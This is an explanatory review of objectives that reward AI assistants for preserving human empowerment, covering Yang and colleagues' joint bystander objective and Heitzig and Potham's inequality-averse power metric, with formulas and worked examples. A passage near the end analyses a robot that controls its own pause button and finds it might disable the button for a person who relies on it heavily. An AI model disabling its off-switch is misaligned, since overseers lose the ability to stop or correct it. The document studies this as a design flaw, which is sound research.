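A simple remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, J_U + J_B. Yang and colleagues take this joint objective from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which adds an empowerment bonus to the agents' task reward. In the assistance experiments, the assistant's entire objective is this sum instead of the user's empowerment.

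The test of the joint objective used 110 layouts where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. The ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose significantly and the user's fell significantly. In one layout illustrated in the paper, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of assistance.

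The 2025 conference abstract described extensions that empower one person without harming another. In the later results, however, protecting the bystander reduced the help the user received. Changing the weights would change how much help the user loses, but Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

A sum also ignores how empowerment is shared. Suppose the user and the bystander each have 1 bit, and the assistant can raise the user to 3 bits by reducing the bystander to 0. The total rises from 2 bits to 3, so the joint objective rewards the assistant for removing all of the bystander's empowerment.

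### Protecting the person with the least power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham design an objective that makes such trades much harder in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). The objective is based on how well each person could attain many possible goals. A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. The first three formulas are

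C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ_h × the expected C_g of the next state

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s))

C_g is the person's discounted chance of attaining goal g, and is 0 if the world reaches a final state before the person attains it. I_h combines the chances for all of person h's goals into a measure of that person's power, and P combines everyone's power at one moment. A person who can attain any of four goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power.

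The assistant also has to consider the future. Starting at time t, it scores a state by

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ_u γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−η P(s_u)))^ρ]

where u runs over the present and all later times and γ_r is the assistant's discount factor. The assistant tends to choose actions that lead to a high L but doesn't always take the best one, in case the metric has missed something important.

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from requirements that a measure of power should meet. The table lists the main ones, which work in combination.

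| Requirement | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| All goals count in the same way, and unattainable goals add nothing | A sum over goals |
| Reliable control of a few goals is better than unreliable control of many | ζ greater than 1 |
| Power in two unrelated settings adds up | A logarithm |
| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change the ranking | Powers of C and exponentials of I |
| Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement | ξ greater than 0 |

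With ζ = 2, the value they favour, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses can reach each of four goals with probability ½, which gives log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit.

Some of the design choices don't follow from the requirements. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula for C because it was the simplest that met their conditions. They made η and ρ positive so that the assistant would avoid large swings in power over time and uncertainty about the future.

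In the example of the user and the bystander, P with ξ = 1 is 0 when both have 1 bit of empowerment. If the user's empowerment rises to 3 bits and the bystander's falls to 0, P falls to −log₂(1/8 + 1), or −0.17. No gain for the user could make up for the bystander's loss, because the bystander's term in the sum is 1, which keeps P below 0.

This protection weakens as more people benefit. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k others who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person falling from 1 bit to 0, provided that k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee holds against gains by only one other person. If two others each rose above 2 bits, the trade would increase P. Protecting a person's last bit against gains by a million others would require ξ to be about 20, and P would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful person. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion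 to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

### Too many options, and a pause button

One of their examples asks how many options an assistant should offer. The person wants one of k options and follows the noisily rational model, with β measuring how reliably they pick it. Channel capacity is log₂ k, so an assistant maximising it would keep adding options. Under the new metric, the best number is about

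(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. The person picks the right one 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they would be right only 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits.

The person being helped could also lose control of the assistant. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable its own pause button, and they conclude that it will usually enable the button. In their simulation, the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the robot enables the button if the chance of a press at each step is below about 1 in 11.

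However, their calculation uses y^(−ξη) for a person with y bits of power, whereas their own formula for L gives 2^(−ξηy). With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, the correct formula leads to the condition

chance of a press < 1 / (γ_r (2^d − 1))

The limit is about 1 in 1,000 for d = 10 and about 1 in 3 for d = 2. So the robot would allow pausing when its help is worth little, but might disable the button for someone who relies on it heavily.

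### What an estimator has to provide

To estimate a bystander's influence, Yang and colleagues need a simulator and a list of the moves that person can make. They don't need the person's goals or habits, because everyone in the simulation moves at random. Even this may be too much information to obtain when there are many bystanders, since the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

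Heitzig and Potham's method requires a model of the world, a set of possible goals for every person, and a prediction of how each person would act given each goal. The predictions should account for what people know, the mistakes they make, and how they respond to what the assistant has already done. In a building with 10 people and 25 possible destinations each, the assistant has to estimate 250 probabilities of success in every state, one for each person and destination. Those probabilities depend on the assistant's own policy, so they change as it learns.

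A person's measured empowerment depends on how the designer lists the goals. Someone who can reliably get to the kitchen gains one goal if the kitchen is listed as a single goal, but eight if the list has eight separate spots in the kitchen. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest treating every possible state as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states.

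An error in the behaviour model can also reduce the person's empowerment. In the menu example, an assistant that assumes β = 4 when the true value is 3 would offer 54 options instead of 19, leaving the person with 2.0 bits instead of 2.4.

Comparing people also makes constant errors in estimated power more serious. These errors do not change the ranking of actions when an assistant serves one person, or maximises the sum J_U + J_B over episodes of equal length, because the differences between actions stay the same. But an inequality-averse objective such as P requires accurate levels of power for each person. With ξ = 1, overestimating one person's power by 3 bits divides their term in P by eight, so the assistant gives much less weight to anything that happens to them. For example, an assistant that wrongly assumed a wheelchair user could climb stairs would overestimate their power and protect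 them less as a result.

Heitzig and Potham leave scalable estimation to later work, and the 2026 paper contains no experiments. Its 2025 predecessor, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested a similar metric in one small grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The program first learned how the person would act for each possible goal if they expected the worst from the robot unless it had committed to something better. It then learned the robot's policy and the person's chances of success together. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Because there was only one person in the grid, the test couldn't show how the metric divides power between people.
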